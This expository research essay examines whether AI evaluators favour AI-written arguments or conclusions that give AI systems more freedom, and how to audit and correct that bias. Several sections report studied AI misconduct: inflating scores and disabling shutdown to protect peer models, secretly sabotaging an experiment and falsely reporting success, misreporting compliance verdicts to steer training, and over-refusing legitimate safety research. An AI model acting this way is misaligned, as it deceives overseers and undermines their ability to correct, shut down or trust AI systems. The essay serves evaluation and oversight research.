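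Carlsmith proposes automating empirical research first and using it to improve methods for evaluating conceptual work, for example by running many experiments on scalable oversight. He is cautiously optimistic that AI systems could reach the level of top human alignment researchers this way without major conceptual advances, but accepts that such advances may be necessary.

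## Whether the preference is motivated reasoning on AI's behalf

Most experiments so far compare arguments by different authors. An evaluator could also favour certain conclusions, whoever argues for them. For example, it might accept a weak argument that an AI agent needs less supervision and reject an equally weak argument that it needs more. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning when people do it. In a safety assessment, this bias could do more harm than a preference for AI-written prose, because it would push every decision in the same direction.

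### Motivated reasoning in people and models

The psychologist Ziva Kunda set out the standard theory in a 1990 review, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*. She distinguished accuracy goals, where people want to reach the right conclusion, from directional goals, where they want to reach a particular one. People with a directional goal still need a justification that they think would convince an impartial observer, so the goal influences their conclusion indirectly, through what they remember, which rules they apply and how hard they look for faults.

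In one of Kunda's experiments, men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found it less convincing than women who drank little, but men's coffee drinking made no such difference. The difference among women appeared only when the article described the health risk as serious. People who stood to lose more if the claim was true demanded better evidence for it.

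The concept of motivated reasoning can apply to an AI evaluator even if we don't settle whether models have desires. We can call a conclusion welcome to an evaluator if it supports an outcome that the evaluator's behaviour elsewhere tends to bring about. For example, if an evaluator acts to stop other models from being shut down, the conclusion that they should keep running is welcome to it. An evaluator's reasoning is motivated if it accepts welcome conclusions on less evidence than unwelcome ones.

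Several other faults could produce similar scores. They differ in how an evaluator would treat a person's argument for giving AI agents more freedom:

| Explanation | What raises the score | Score for a human-written argument for more AI freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Stylistic habit | Machine-like wording | Too low, because the wording is human |
| In-group bias | An author the evaluator takes to be an AI | Too low, because the author is human |
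| Motivated reasoning | A welcome conclusion | Too high, because the evaluator overlooks faults |
| Deliberate strategy | The expected effect of the score | Too high, although the evaluator has noticed the faults |

Studies of language models often use the term "motivated reasoning" more loosely. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) added hints to multiple-choice questions, and models sometimes switched to the hinted answer and justified it without mentioning the hint. A simple classifier that read a model's internal activity before it had written any reasoning could predict this behaviour as well as another model that read the finished reasoning. This suggests that a model can lean towards an answer before it starts to give reasons. But the models had no stake in the answer they were rationalising, since it was no better for them than any other.

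*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) comes closer to Kunda's meaning, because training pushed the models in a particular direction. Reinforcement learning rewarded behaviour that contradicted the models' written principles, and their reasoning contained more and more excuses for that behaviour as training went on. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rated the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). A much smaller judge, Llama 3 8B, was unreliable, and the researchers disagreed with many of its verdicts. An evaluator could become biased towards AI in the same way if its training rewarded verdicts that favoured AI systems, even unintentionally.

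### Whose interest it would serve

Suppose a Claude model is evaluating a report that recommends tighter controls after another Claude agent switched off a monitoring tool. The evaluator might mark the report down because the controls would apply to it, or to Claude models in general. It might instead want to protect the reputation of Anthropic, Claude's developer, or to avoid a precedent that could restrict all AI systems.

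The interests of an evaluator's model family, its developer and AI systems as a class sometimes conflict, so researchers can test which one the evaluator favours. Evidence that a competitor's model is dangerous may help the evaluator's developer but hurt AI systems as a class. A Claude evaluator that accepts such evidence about GPT models but finds fault with the same evidence about Claude is favouring its family or developer. A complaint about the developer's billing would help to separate those two, since it reflects badly on the company but not on its models.

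Models might also favour AI as an industry. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models included AI in most of their lists of recommended investments, courses, careers and start-ups, and usually ranked it first when they did. Changing only a job's title from a matched non-AI title to an AI-related one raised the models' salary predictions by about 10%. This bias may come from enthusiasm about AI in the training data. It could lead a grader to overrate proposals that use AI, but it gives the grader no obvious reason to resist an argument for supervising AI systems more closely.

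### Whether it matters if anything is wanted

On one view, the cause of the bias hardly matters. If AI evaluators consistently accept weaker arguments for giving AI systems more freedom, oversight will loosen without good reason, whether the evaluators have goals or have only absorbed a pattern from their training data. Errors in one direction add up over many decisions, while random errors partly cancel out. Psychologists also diagnose motivated reasoning in people from their behaviour, because people who reason this way usually think they are being objective. It would be odd to hold AI evaluators to a different standard by requiring proof of an inner wish.

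Sceptics reply that an evaluator that favours machine-like prose should favour it just as much in an argument for shutting down an AI system. If the conclusion doesn't affect the evaluator's judgement, its reasoning isn't motivated, and treating it as biased towards AI interests could lead developers to the wrong remedy. Rewriting every argument in the same style should remove the effect of a stylistic preference. It would do little about an evaluator that looked harder for faults in unwelcome conclusions, and an evaluator acting strategically might behave well whenever it suspected it was being tested.

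However, an evaluator's preference for AI writing style can still bias it towards certain conclusions if AI and human authors tend to argue for different things. Suppose, for illustration, that 70 of 100 AI-written arguments and 40 of 100 human-written ones favour more freedom for AI systems, and that an evaluator adds one point to every AI-written argument because of its style. AI authors then wrote 64% of the arguments for more freedom (70 of 110) and 33% of the arguments against it (30 of 90). Arguments for more freedom therefore gain 0.3 points more on average, although the evaluator ignores what they conclude. This evaluator favours AI systems in practice, but rewriting the arguments in a common style would remove the bias.

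AI authors could plausibly lean towards more freedom for AI systems, since the AI-written abstracts in Li and colleagues' simulated conference kept a positive tone even when they discussed risks. But nobody has shown that they do, and developers' training could make them lean the other way.

It is also unclear whether models share the human tendency toward motivated reasoning. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four studies of political motivated reasoning with ten models from five families. Without an assigned persona, the models didn't reproduce the human pattern. This is evidence against the idea that models simply inherit motivated reasoning from human writing. But models have no stake in party-political questions, so the result may not apply to questions about AI.

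Other researchers have given models demographic traits or personalities to test whether the models then show motivated reasoning. A positive result would show that a model can imitate a biased person, which is different from having a bias of its own. The distinction may be less clear for AI evaluators, because their instructions often give them an identity, such as "Claude" or "an AI reviewer". If a model's training data contain many stories in which AI systems seek freedom, telling it that it is an AI might be enough to bias it in favour of AI systems.

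The October 2025 study *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* suggests that models' commitments can be weak. Before debating moral dilemmas and other subjective questions, four models stated their own views repeatedly, and the researchers kept the 145 questions on which rewording did not change those views. When the models then chose a side to defend, they often abandoned their own view if they had learned that the judge was likely to oppose it, but rarely did so if they knew nothing about the judge.

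Although the debaters were more persuasive when they defended their own view, GPT-5-chat rated their arguments against that view as clearer and more relevant. One explanation raised in the study, with doubts about whether it applies to AI, is that arguing against a belief may take more elaborate work, as lying does for people. The judges in both comparisons were also models, so their own opinions may have influenced the results. The study did not test motivated reasoning, because the debaters had beliefs about the questions but nothing to gain from the answers.

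An evaluator could also be biased against AI systems. Developers train models to accept human oversight, and a model that generalized too broadly from this training might hold any argument for AI freedom to an unreasonably high standard. A good test must be able to detect bias in either direction.

### Varying the author and the conclusion

Researchers can separate a stylistic habit from motivated reasoning by varying the author and the conclusion independently:

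1. They choose questions about how much freedom AI systems should have, such as whether an agent may restart its own jobs without approval.
2. For each question, a person and a model each write one argument for more freedom and one for less.
3. A blind human panel rates the four texts, and the researchers keep the sets that the panel rates about equally.
4. AI evaluators score each text separately, without any information about its author.

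Two differences then summarise the scores:

**author effect = average score of AI-written arguments − average score of human-written arguments**

**conclusion effect = average score of arguments for more freedom − average score of arguments for less**

The following scores, out of 10, are invented. They show how four evaluators might rate texts of equal quality:

| Evaluator | AI author, more freedom | AI author, less freedom | Human author, more freedom | Human author, less freedom | Author effect | Conclusion effect |
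|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 8 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Evaluator A favours machine-written prose, whatever its conclusion. Evaluator B favours more freedom for AI systems, whoever argues for it. Evaluator C does both. Evaluator D shows the same two preferences as C on average, but it raises its score only when an AI argues for AI freedom, which looks more like loyalty to an ally than two separate habits.

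Suppose evaluator A favours arguments written in a machine-like style, and evaluator B favours arguments for giving AI more freedom. If an AI-written assessment recommended more freedom and a human critic argued for less, both evaluators would give the assessment 7 and the critic 6. Nobody could tell from these scores whether an evaluator was responding to the style or the conclusion. Rewriting the critic's argument in a machine-like style would raise its score from A but not from B.

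D is harder to distinguish from C than A is from B, because researchers have to compare the conclusion effect for AI authors (2 points for D) with the effect for human authors (0). With the same number of texts, this comparison has twice the random error of either average effect, so it needs four times as many texts to be equally precise.

### Belief and motive

A conclusion effect can also come from an honest belief. An evaluator that already thinks a claim is probably false has some reason to examine arguments for it more closely. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, the judge chose the same side in about 85% of repeated debates on a question, regardless of which models were arguing. The study attributes much of this to the judge's prior beliefs. Some sides were probably also easier to defend, and neither explanation requires motivated reasoning.

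Changing the stated stakes can help separate belief from motive, as it did in Kunda's caffeine experiment. Researchers could tell the evaluator in one condition that its scores are for an exercise, and in the other that the scores will decide whether a developer relaxes its oversight of AI agents. The arguments and evidence stay the same, so an evaluator relying only on its beliefs would have no reason to favour AI freedom more in the second condition. To use invented figures again, if evaluator B's conclusion effect were 0.2 points in the exercise and 1 point when told the decision was real, the extra 0.8 points would suggest a motive.

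Caution can't easily explain a tilt towards AI freedom that grows with the stakes. Higher stakes can justify a higher standard of proof, so a cautious evaluator should become stricter about relaxing oversight when the decision is real, which would shrink or reverse the tilt. A model might still change its behaviour because a dramatic statement of the stakes suggests that it is being tested.

This comparison also depends less on the human panel. If people underrated arguments for AI freedom, the error would affect both conditions equally, because both use the same texts.

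An evaluator that deliberately favours one conclusion would also respond to the stakes. To distinguish this from motivated reasoning, researchers could plant the same flaw, such as a sample too small to support the claim, in arguments for both conclusions and ask the evaluator to list the faults before scoring. If it lists the flaw only in the unwelcome argument, it has applied different standards to the two, which suggests motivated reasoning. If it lists the flaw in both but still passes the welcome one, it has recognised the problem and ignored it, which suggests a deliberate strategy.

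A final control would replace the AI agents in the arguments with junior human employees. An evaluator that also favoured giving the employees more freedom would show a general preference for autonomy rather than a bias towards AI.

### Loyalty to a family or developer

Anthropic checks whether its models are lenient towards Claude when they review records of an agent's work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test in which models rated the safety of an agent's behaviour from 0 to 10. Some of the agents had done something unacceptable, such as giving themselves extra permissions. The prompt attributed each record to either Claude or another leading model, but a model outside the test had produced them all.

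Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 scored records attributed to Claude less than 0.2 points higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 showed clearer favouritism, especially when their instructions reminded them that they were Claude. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the later system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Mythos Preview also stayed below 0.2 points and that Sonnet 4.6 fell between it and Haiku 4.5.

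The label in this test also determines which model a high score makes look safe. A lenient evaluator could be favouring a familiar name or resisting the conclusion that Claude is unsafe, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations. To separate them, researchers could have Claude criticise another Claude model's behaviour and see whether evaluators favoured the critic or the model being criticised.

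The evidence of loyalty to developers is stronger. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. The requests were of 25 kinds, such as asking whether an article was correct or what it implied about the company. Other models then rated how favourable each answer was. Finke and Casper registered their hypotheses and methods in advance.

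Some models are more positive than others, and some stories are more damaging. The statistical analysis allows for both, and what remains is roughly

**partiality = (company's models on its own stories − company's models on other stories) − (other models on the company's stories − other models on other stories)**

Partiality could range from −1 to 1, where 1 would mean that a company's models were entirely favourable to that company and entirely unfavourable to the others. It was 0.148 for xAI, 0.082 for DeepSeek, 0.047 for Anthropic and 0.036 for OpenAI. Finke and Casper found no evidence of partiality for Google, Meta or Alibaba. Controlling for the date at which each model's knowledge ends barely changed the results.

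In one example, DeepSeek V4 Pro read a report that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of improperly harvesting its data. Asked whether this was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more, the model answered that the accusation was unsubstantiated and came from a competitor, and pointed out that OpenAI faced lawsuits over its own use of data. Each of these points could be fair. The bias becomes visible only when researchers compare many of these answers with the model's answers about other companies.

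This resembles motivated reasoning in Kunda's sense, because the models give plausible reasons for a conclusion that suits one party. Finke and Casper offer three possible causes. A company may have trained its models to protect its reputation, or may have caused this by accident, for example by training them on employees' writing. A model may also have developed the goal itself, to preserve itself or gain influence. The experiment can't show which explanation is right. An accidental cause could also work by changing what a model believes, if the model has read more of its developer's side of each story.

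The newest models were the least biased at all four companies whose models showed an effect. This may be progress, or newer models may be better at recognising when they are being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 said they suspected a test in at least 23 answers, all of them about events too recent for the models to know about.

Finke and Casper also checked whether the models that rated the answers favoured their own developers, and found no sign that they did. These evaluators did not know which company's model had written each answer. Models therefore showed partiality when discussing a story about their developer, but not when grading anonymous discussions of it. A Claude model asked to evaluate criticism of Anthropic's safety work would fall between these two cases, because it would be grading but would know that its developer's reputation was at stake.

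*Section 4a*, from the same outside summary, reports that Anthropic's own audits found less self-serving bias in Mythos Preview than in any earlier model. The bias that did appear was a reluctance to disparage Anthropic, not loyalty to the model itself.

### Protecting other models

Several experiments in 2026 tested whether models act to protect other AI systems. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) found that all eight models tested sometimes did so without being instructed to. In some tasks, the model had to evaluate 20 pieces of another agent's work, knowing that the operators would retire the agent if its score was too low. The work was bad enough to fail, but some models inflated the score. In other tasks, models disabled a shutdown mechanism or copied the other agent's parameters to a safe server. They did this most for agents that had cooperated with them before,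 at rates of up to 99%.

This is direct evidence that an AI evaluator may misreport a score to protect an AI, but not necessarily that it is biased towards AI, because a model might protect anyone whose future depended on its verdict. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication, tested this by replacing the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, misconduct on behalf of the human and the AI did not differ significantly. The comparison used only one of the original study's three ways of telling the model about its past dealings with the colleague, and it may have missed a small difference. But the finding counts against a specific loyalty to AI systems, at least in these models.

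In the replication, an AI classifier also found that when Kimi K2.5 broke its instructions by copying the agent's parameters, its reasoning acknowledged the conflict and gave a reason for going ahead in 99% of cases. This is closer to a deliberate strategy than to the motivated reasoning of Kunda's coffee drinkers, who had persuaded themselves that the article was weak.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a clearer case of an AI acting on behalf of AI interests. In a fictional research project, the staff planned to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The AI agent running the experiment had objected that this would leave the model unable to withdraw its consent. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. In one run it overwrote the data specifying what to remove with zeros, then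 reported that the job had succeeded.

Ten of the other eleven models never interfered secretly, although most sometimes blocked or changed the experiment and told the team. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce such failures, so these rates don't show how often the failures would happen in ordinary use. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini also voiced a suspicion that it was being tested.

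Behaviour that seems to serve AI interests can have a mundane explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 and other models of its generation refused about 60% of a set of reasonable requests for help with AI safety research, and Opus 4.6 still refused 14%. In one case, a researcher wanted help disguising safety tests so that models could not recognise them. Opus 4.6 refused, claiming that this would undermine safety evaluations, although the purpose was to improve them. A model that wanted to keep recognising tests might give the same excuse.

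Anthropic examined the model's internal activity for signs that it was hiding its real reason for refusing. Features associated with harmful and deceptive requests became active while the model was still reading the researcher's message, and no new features associated with concealment became active when it gave its odd explanation. The model had apparently mistaken talk of deceiving a model for a harmful request. Small changes of wording often avoided such refusals. Anthropic published this analysis for one representative example, so other refusals could have other causes.

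### Verdicts that depend on their consequences

The experiment closest to the test of stakes comes from the same report by Lynch and colleagues. While reviewing safety audits, they noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the evaluator, sometimes recorded that other Claude models had followed instructions when they had refused to run experiments that would distress fictional AI subjects.

To find out why, Lynch and colleagues collected 18 records in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an order. Some orders involved experiments meant to distress AI systems, and others involved mass surveillance of citizens. AI evaluators had to say whether the model had complied, and the correct answer was always no. The researchers kept the records the same and varied only a sentence about how the developer would use the answer.

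In the standard version, training would discourage whatever the evaluator marked as non-compliant, so a truthful answer would make future models less likely to refuse. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer in 85.6% of 90 attempts. In the reversed version, training would discourage whatever the evaluator marked as compliant, so a truthful answer would help preserve the refusals. Mythos Preview's error rate fell to 16.7% in this version, and was 27.8% when no consequence was stated. Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4% in the standard version to 3.3% in the reversed one.

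These Claude models gave different verdicts on the same evidence depending on the verdict's consequences. Style and loyalty to the author cannot explain this, because both stayed the same. An evaluator that was merely lenient towards Claude would have excused the refusals in every version.

The written reasoning suggests a mixture of strategy and motivated reasoning. Some evaluators stated the literal answer, objected to its effect on training and then gave the other answer. Others reinterpreted the question. One argued that a model that refused a harmful order was compliant because it had complied with Anthropic's guidelines. Kunda's theory predicts justifications like this, because they let an evaluator reach the answer it prefers while appearing to follow the rules.

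If evaluators depend on such loopholes, closing them should reduce the errors. Lynch and colleagues added a stricter definition that counted any refusal as non-compliance, even for ethical reasons. Mythos Preview's error rate fell from 85.6% to 6.7% in the standard version. But it gave no valid answer in 75.6% of attempts, mostly because it declined, so it was correct in only about 18%. Opus 4.8 answered correctly 92.2% of the time. The stricter definition stopped most of the false answers from both models, but apparently did not make Mythos Preview more willing to give the true one.

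Lynch and colleagues also tested the original definition with an explicit option to decline. Claude models mostly declined, which their developer permits, but Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong answer 26.7% of the time and Opus 4.8 16.7% of the time. Across the Claude models, these errors fell to 3.3% or less when the consequences were reversed. It is hard to attribute the wrong answers merely to confusion about the form, since the models could have declined.

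It is less clear whose interests the evaluators were protecting. The overall rates combine refusals that protect AI, such as refusing to distress AI systems, with refusals that protect people, such as refusing to help with mass surveillance. The evaluators may have been defending ethical behaviour in general. In some of its reasoning, Opus 4.8 described the training as a change to future versions of itself, which suggests an interest in preserving its own values. Elsewhere, it mentioned only the harm of teaching an AI to obey such orders.

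Models from other developers gave wrong answers much less often in the standard version, at rates from 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 14.4% for Kimi K2.6. This doesn't show that they are safer evaluators in general, because Lynch and colleagues chose behaviour that Claude models tend to treat as morally important and did not search as hard for conclusions that other models might be biased towards.

None of these studies varies the author and the conclusion independently, so none fully tests for motivated reasoning. The experiment by Lynch and colleagues would need two additions to come close. The first is records of human employees refusing the same orders, with the evaluator's answer deciding how the company trains future staff. The second is records of behaviour that restricts AI systems for people's benefit, such as an agent reporting another agent's misconduct. An evaluator that defended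 only ethical behaviour should protect both the humans' refusals and the agent's report. One that reasoned on AI's behalf should protect the AI's refusal to distress AI systems but let training discourage the report.

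## Ways to detect and reduce the preference

A remedy helps only if it addresses the cause of the preference. For example, hiding the author's name won't stop a grader from rewarding machine-like prose. Some remedies also make an evaluator less accurate, so tests of a remedy should report its effect on accuracy as well as on bias.

### Hiding and swapping labels

The easiest remedy is to withhold authors' names and any statement about their use of AI, so that this information can't affect scores. But AI labels usually lower scores, so hiding them tends to help AI-written work.

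In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 and replaced each paper's AI-use section with standard statements, ranging from no use of AI to full AI authorship. Six AI reviewers then rated the versions. All six gave lower average ratings when the statement said that AI had done all the work, by 0.22 to 4.12 points on a ten-point scale. Three also gave significantly lower ratings when it said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments. Disclosing AI help with writing, code or research made no significant difference.

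Even a small penalty can change which papers a conference accepts. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepted the top 27.4% of papers based on one AI reviewer's ratings. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the reviewer, the agent statement lowered ratings by only 0.19 points on average, but adding it to an accepted paper made the paper 18 percentage points more likely to be rejected than simply having Sonnet review it again. They suggest that conferences keep requiring the statements but consider not showing them to AI reviewers.

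Experimenters can measure a label effect by swapping the labels. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, asked 556 people and 13 models which of two passages better matched a literary style. One passage came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* and the other from GPT-4. They chose the AI passage this often:

| Labels | AI models | People |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 55.3% |
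| Correct | 29.8% | 47.8% |
| Swapped | 64.1% | 61.5% |

Both the models and people favoured whichever passage had the human label, and the models did so more strongly. Averaging the results with correct and swapped labels gives 47% for the models and 55% for people, close to the results without labels. Swapping labels can therefore separate the effect of a label from the effect of the text.

The table also shows why the human panel must be blind. When neither group saw labels, the models' excess preference was −12 points on the 200-point scale used earlier, so they favoured the AI passages less than people did. If only the people had seen labels, and those labels were correct, the excess would have been +3, and the models would have appeared to favour AI more than people did.

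Blinding does not remove any preference for the text itself. The AI graders of the physics proposals favoured AI work even though they were not told who had written it. A capable evaluator may also work out who wrote the text. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the full text of 34 recent papers on language technology that a detector had classified as human-written, and it named at least one author of 76% of them.

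### Rewriting every submission

Having one model rewrite every submission should address a preference for machine-like wording, because every author then benefits from that preference equally. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had a third model rewrite both answers, self-preference fell but did not disappear.

*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) found that the method of rewriting matters. Evaluators compared two answers to a reading-comprehension question, one of which was their own. When the evaluator's own answer was wrong, replacing two of its words with synonyms made the evaluator less likely to choose it. In four models tested as a further check, accuracy on these cases rose by 3 to 7 percentage points. Across all cases where only one of the two answers was right, accuracy improved for six of nine models, with changes ranging from −2.8 to +5.4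 points.

Mahbub and Feng then had each evaluator paraphrase the competing answer, so that both answers were in the evaluator's own style. Self-preference increased. They attribute this to the evaluator choosing the answer it agreed with once it could no longer go by style. If so, paraphrasing can't correct mistakes that an AI author and an AI evaluator share.

It is less certain that the synonyms worked by hiding authorship. One of the four additional models, Kimi K2, became 3.3 points more accurate in cases where its own answer was wrong, even though its ability to recognise its own answers fell by only 1.1 points. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to a version of this experiment, two of three models showed no self-preference to begin with.

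Rewriting can also leave ideas recognisable. Desai and colleagues had a model paraphrase texts to disguise their human authors. Opus 5.5's success rate at naming an author of a research paper fell only from 34.7% to 31.4%, probably because the subject matter remained, but for a set of private peer reviews it fell from about 41% to 15%.

Rewriting can also make scoring less accurate, because a clear explanation can be a sign of clear thinking and rewriting removes that evidence. The model may also make a vague plan sound specific, so authors should approve the new version before anyone scores it. The rewritten text is most useful as a second measurement. If the score gap between AI and human proposals shrinks after rewriting, wording was probably part of the cause, and any remaining gap comes from something else.

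### Changing how the evaluator judges

A rubric can reduce an evaluator's reliance on its overall impression. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had models compare answers one quality at a time instead of choosing the better answer overall, which reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5%. They measured self-preference on pairs of AI-written answers that two other models had rated as equally good, so the result may not apply to a general preference for AI text.

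A rubric can also strengthen the preference if it rewards what models do by habit, as the one for the physics proposals may have done. Questions with checkable answers would be harder to satisfy by habit. For example, a grader could ask whether the dataset named in the plan contains the necessary measurements, or which result would show that the idea is wrong.

Even with a rubric of checkable criteria, the evaluator has to do the checking. In the experiment by Pombal and colleagues, GPT-5 missed many faults in its own code that running the tests would have exposed. Few claims in a safety proposal are as easy to check, so such a rubric will cover only part of what an evaluator has to judge.

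Asking a model to reason before it votes is less dependable. Roytburg and colleagues found that this reduced self-preference in some models but increased it in the Qwen models.

Developers can also adjust an evaluator's internal activity while it judges, a technique known as activation steering. In *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), this reversed up to 97% of the evaluator's unwarranted votes for its own answers. But according to Mahbub and Feng, it also reversed roughly half of the votes in which the evaluator had correctly chosen its own answer.

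### Panels of AI evaluators

A panel of models from several developers reduces the effect of self-preference and same-family preference, because each model's favouritism affects only some of the votes. It can't remove a preference that all the models share. For example, a panel of the two main AI graders in the physics study would still have had an excess preference of about 0.9 points.

Models also share many of their mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth depends on the average correlation between its members' errors:

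**effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)**

The average correlation between the models was 0.39, so the nine together were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similarly correlated models could never raise that total above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never all be wrong together.

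*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar result for ten open-weight models, which together were worth 3.5 independent votes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also found that judges from different model families made correlated errors when they all received the same prompt.

A panel may not be more accurate than its best member. In Kohli's experiment, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the panel was right 77.7% of the time and its best member 84.2%. A panel can still be useful because nobody knows in advance which model is best on a fuzzy question, and a panel protects against choosing an unusually poor or biased one.

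Agreement between models can also hide a shared bias. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared how models described their own behaviour with how AI and human judges rated it. The AI judges' ratings tended to match the models' self-descriptions, but the human ratings did not. Adding more AI judges would have strengthened the apparent support for the wrong conclusion that the self-descriptions were accurate.

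### Human panels and mixed deliberation

Human reviewers can supply judgements that don't depend on the models' shared preferences, but they often disagree about research proposals. Discussion helps them agree, as it did for the AI safety researchers who rated proposals for TASTE. It also makes their opinions less independent, since one confident person can sway the rest. Reviewers should therefore record a private score before the discussion and a revised score after it.

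In a panel of AI and human graders, the human scores dilute the AI's preference. If one AI grader with an excess preference of 0.9 points joins two blind human reviewers and each score counts equally, the panel's excess is 0.3 points. Adding a second AI grader with the same preference raises the excess to 0.45.

This arithmetic holds only if the people keep their own opinions. If they deliberate with the AI, it may persuade them to adopt its view. Debate between AI systems can help people judge more accurately, but AI can also be persuasive when it is wrong. It is safer for people to score the work before they read the AI's comments, and for the AI to point out specific faults without giving a score. Reviewers can then check each reported fault and change their scores only if it is real.

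### Judging by later results

The results of carrying out ideas can correct a preference that people and models share when they judge the proposals. For example, human ideas overtook AI ideas once researchers had carried out both. These results arrive too late to help with the original decision, but they can show whether a grader should be used again.

A laboratory usually sees results only from the proposals it accepted, but these may be enough to reveal a preference. Suppose a grader is accurate except that it scores AI proposals half a standard deviation too high. An AI proposal that barely passes is then half a standard deviation worse than a human proposal that barely passes. Reviewers could compare the results of these borderline projects without knowing who proposed them. Comparing all the accepted projects would be less reliable, because one group might contain more outstanding proposals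 even if the grader were fair.

A laboratory could fund a few randomly chosen rejected proposals to learn how good they were, since it can't learn this from the accepted projects. This works best for cheap projects with clear outcomes, and worst for conceptual work or predictions about systems that don't yet exist.

### An audit of an AI grader

A research group could measure the excess preference directly:

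1. For each of a set of research questions, a person and a model write a proposal from the same brief, with the same headings and word limit.
2. Human experts score both proposals without knowing who wrote them. They guess the authors only after they have finished scoring.
3. The AI grader scores each proposal separately on the same scale, several times.
4. For each pair, the group subtracts the experts' AI-minus-human gap from the grader's. The average of these differences is the excess preference.
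5. The group repeats the grading with swapped labels and with proposals that a third model has rewritten, to help identify the cause.

The group should match proposals by topic and not by the experts' scores, which are noisy. If AI proposals are better on average, an AI proposal is probably better than a human one with the same score, because the experts are more likely to have underrated it. A fair grader would then tend to score the AI proposal higher and would seem biased.

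A test for this preference should also check that the grader can recognise quality, because one that chooses at random will appear unbiased when the two sides are equally good. Yang and colleagues therefore excluded models that picked the clearly better answer less than 80% of the time.

The number of pairs depends on how much the differences calculated in step 4 vary from pair to pair. For an 80% chance of detecting a real bias with a conventional 5% significance test,

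**pairs needed = ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation / bias)²**

If the standard deviation is 0.8 points, detecting a bias of 0.25 points takes (2.8 × 0.8 / 0.25)² ≈ 80 pairs. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, from the significance test, and 0.84, from the 80% chance of detection. With 80 pairs, the 95% interval would extend about 0.18 points either side of the estimate, so a measured bias of 0.30 would have an interval from 0.12 to 0.48.

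With the same standard deviation, fewer than ten pairs would usually be enough to detect a bias of 0.9 points, like the one in the physics study. Detecting the 0.13-point bias that GPT-4.1 showed on student proposals would take about 300 pairs.

Unreliable human ratings increase the standard deviation of the paired differences. Suppose one expert's score for a proposal typically differs from the average expert opinion by 1 point, and all other sources of variation have a combined standard deviation of 0.49. If m experts score each proposal, the variance of the paired differences is 0.49² + 2 × 1² / m, with the 2 included because each pair contains two proposals.

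| Experts per proposal | Standard deviation | Pairs needed | Human ratings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 281 | 562 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 156 | 624 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 80 | 800 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 55 | 1,100 |

A study with one expert scoring each proposal needs the fewest ratings but more than three times as many proposals as a study with five. Since a good human proposal takes much longer to write than to score, using five or more experts will often be better.

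The calculation also treats every pair as independent. If 20 people write four proposals each, and the differences for one writer's pairs have a correlation of 0.2, the group needs 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6 times as many pairs, or about 128. Extra pairs can't correct a prejudice that the experts share. If they all undervalue AI work, the audit's estimate will be precise but biased.

### Subtracting the estimated bias

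Once an audit has estimated the preference, the simplest correction is to subtract that estimate from the score of every AI-written proposal. This requires knowing which proposals are AI-written, and it gives authors a reason to hide their use of AI. There is also no obvious correction for proposals that people and models wrote together.

The estimate itself can also be wrong because people and models use marking scales differently. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used a regression to allow for this when measuring self-preference. Adapted to a general preference for AI work, it becomes

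**AI grader's score = a + β × human score + γ × AI**

"AI" is 1 for a machine-written proposal and 0 for a human one. β measures how closely the grader's marks follow the human marks, and γ is the extra credit for AI authorship. If a grader gives everything 6.5, β and γ are both zero, so the regression correctly shows no preference, unlike the simple subtraction used for excess preference.

But when human scores are noisy, the regression can show bias where there is none. Suppose AI proposals really are 0.6 points better, and the AI grader scores everything perfectly. If only half of the variation in human scores within each group reflects quality, the regression will estimate β as 0.5. It then attributes only 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 points of the AI lead to quality and wrongly counts the other 0.3 as bias. Simple subtraction would correctly show no bias. If the human scores came from two experts,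 increasing the panel to eight would reduce the false bias to 0.12 points.

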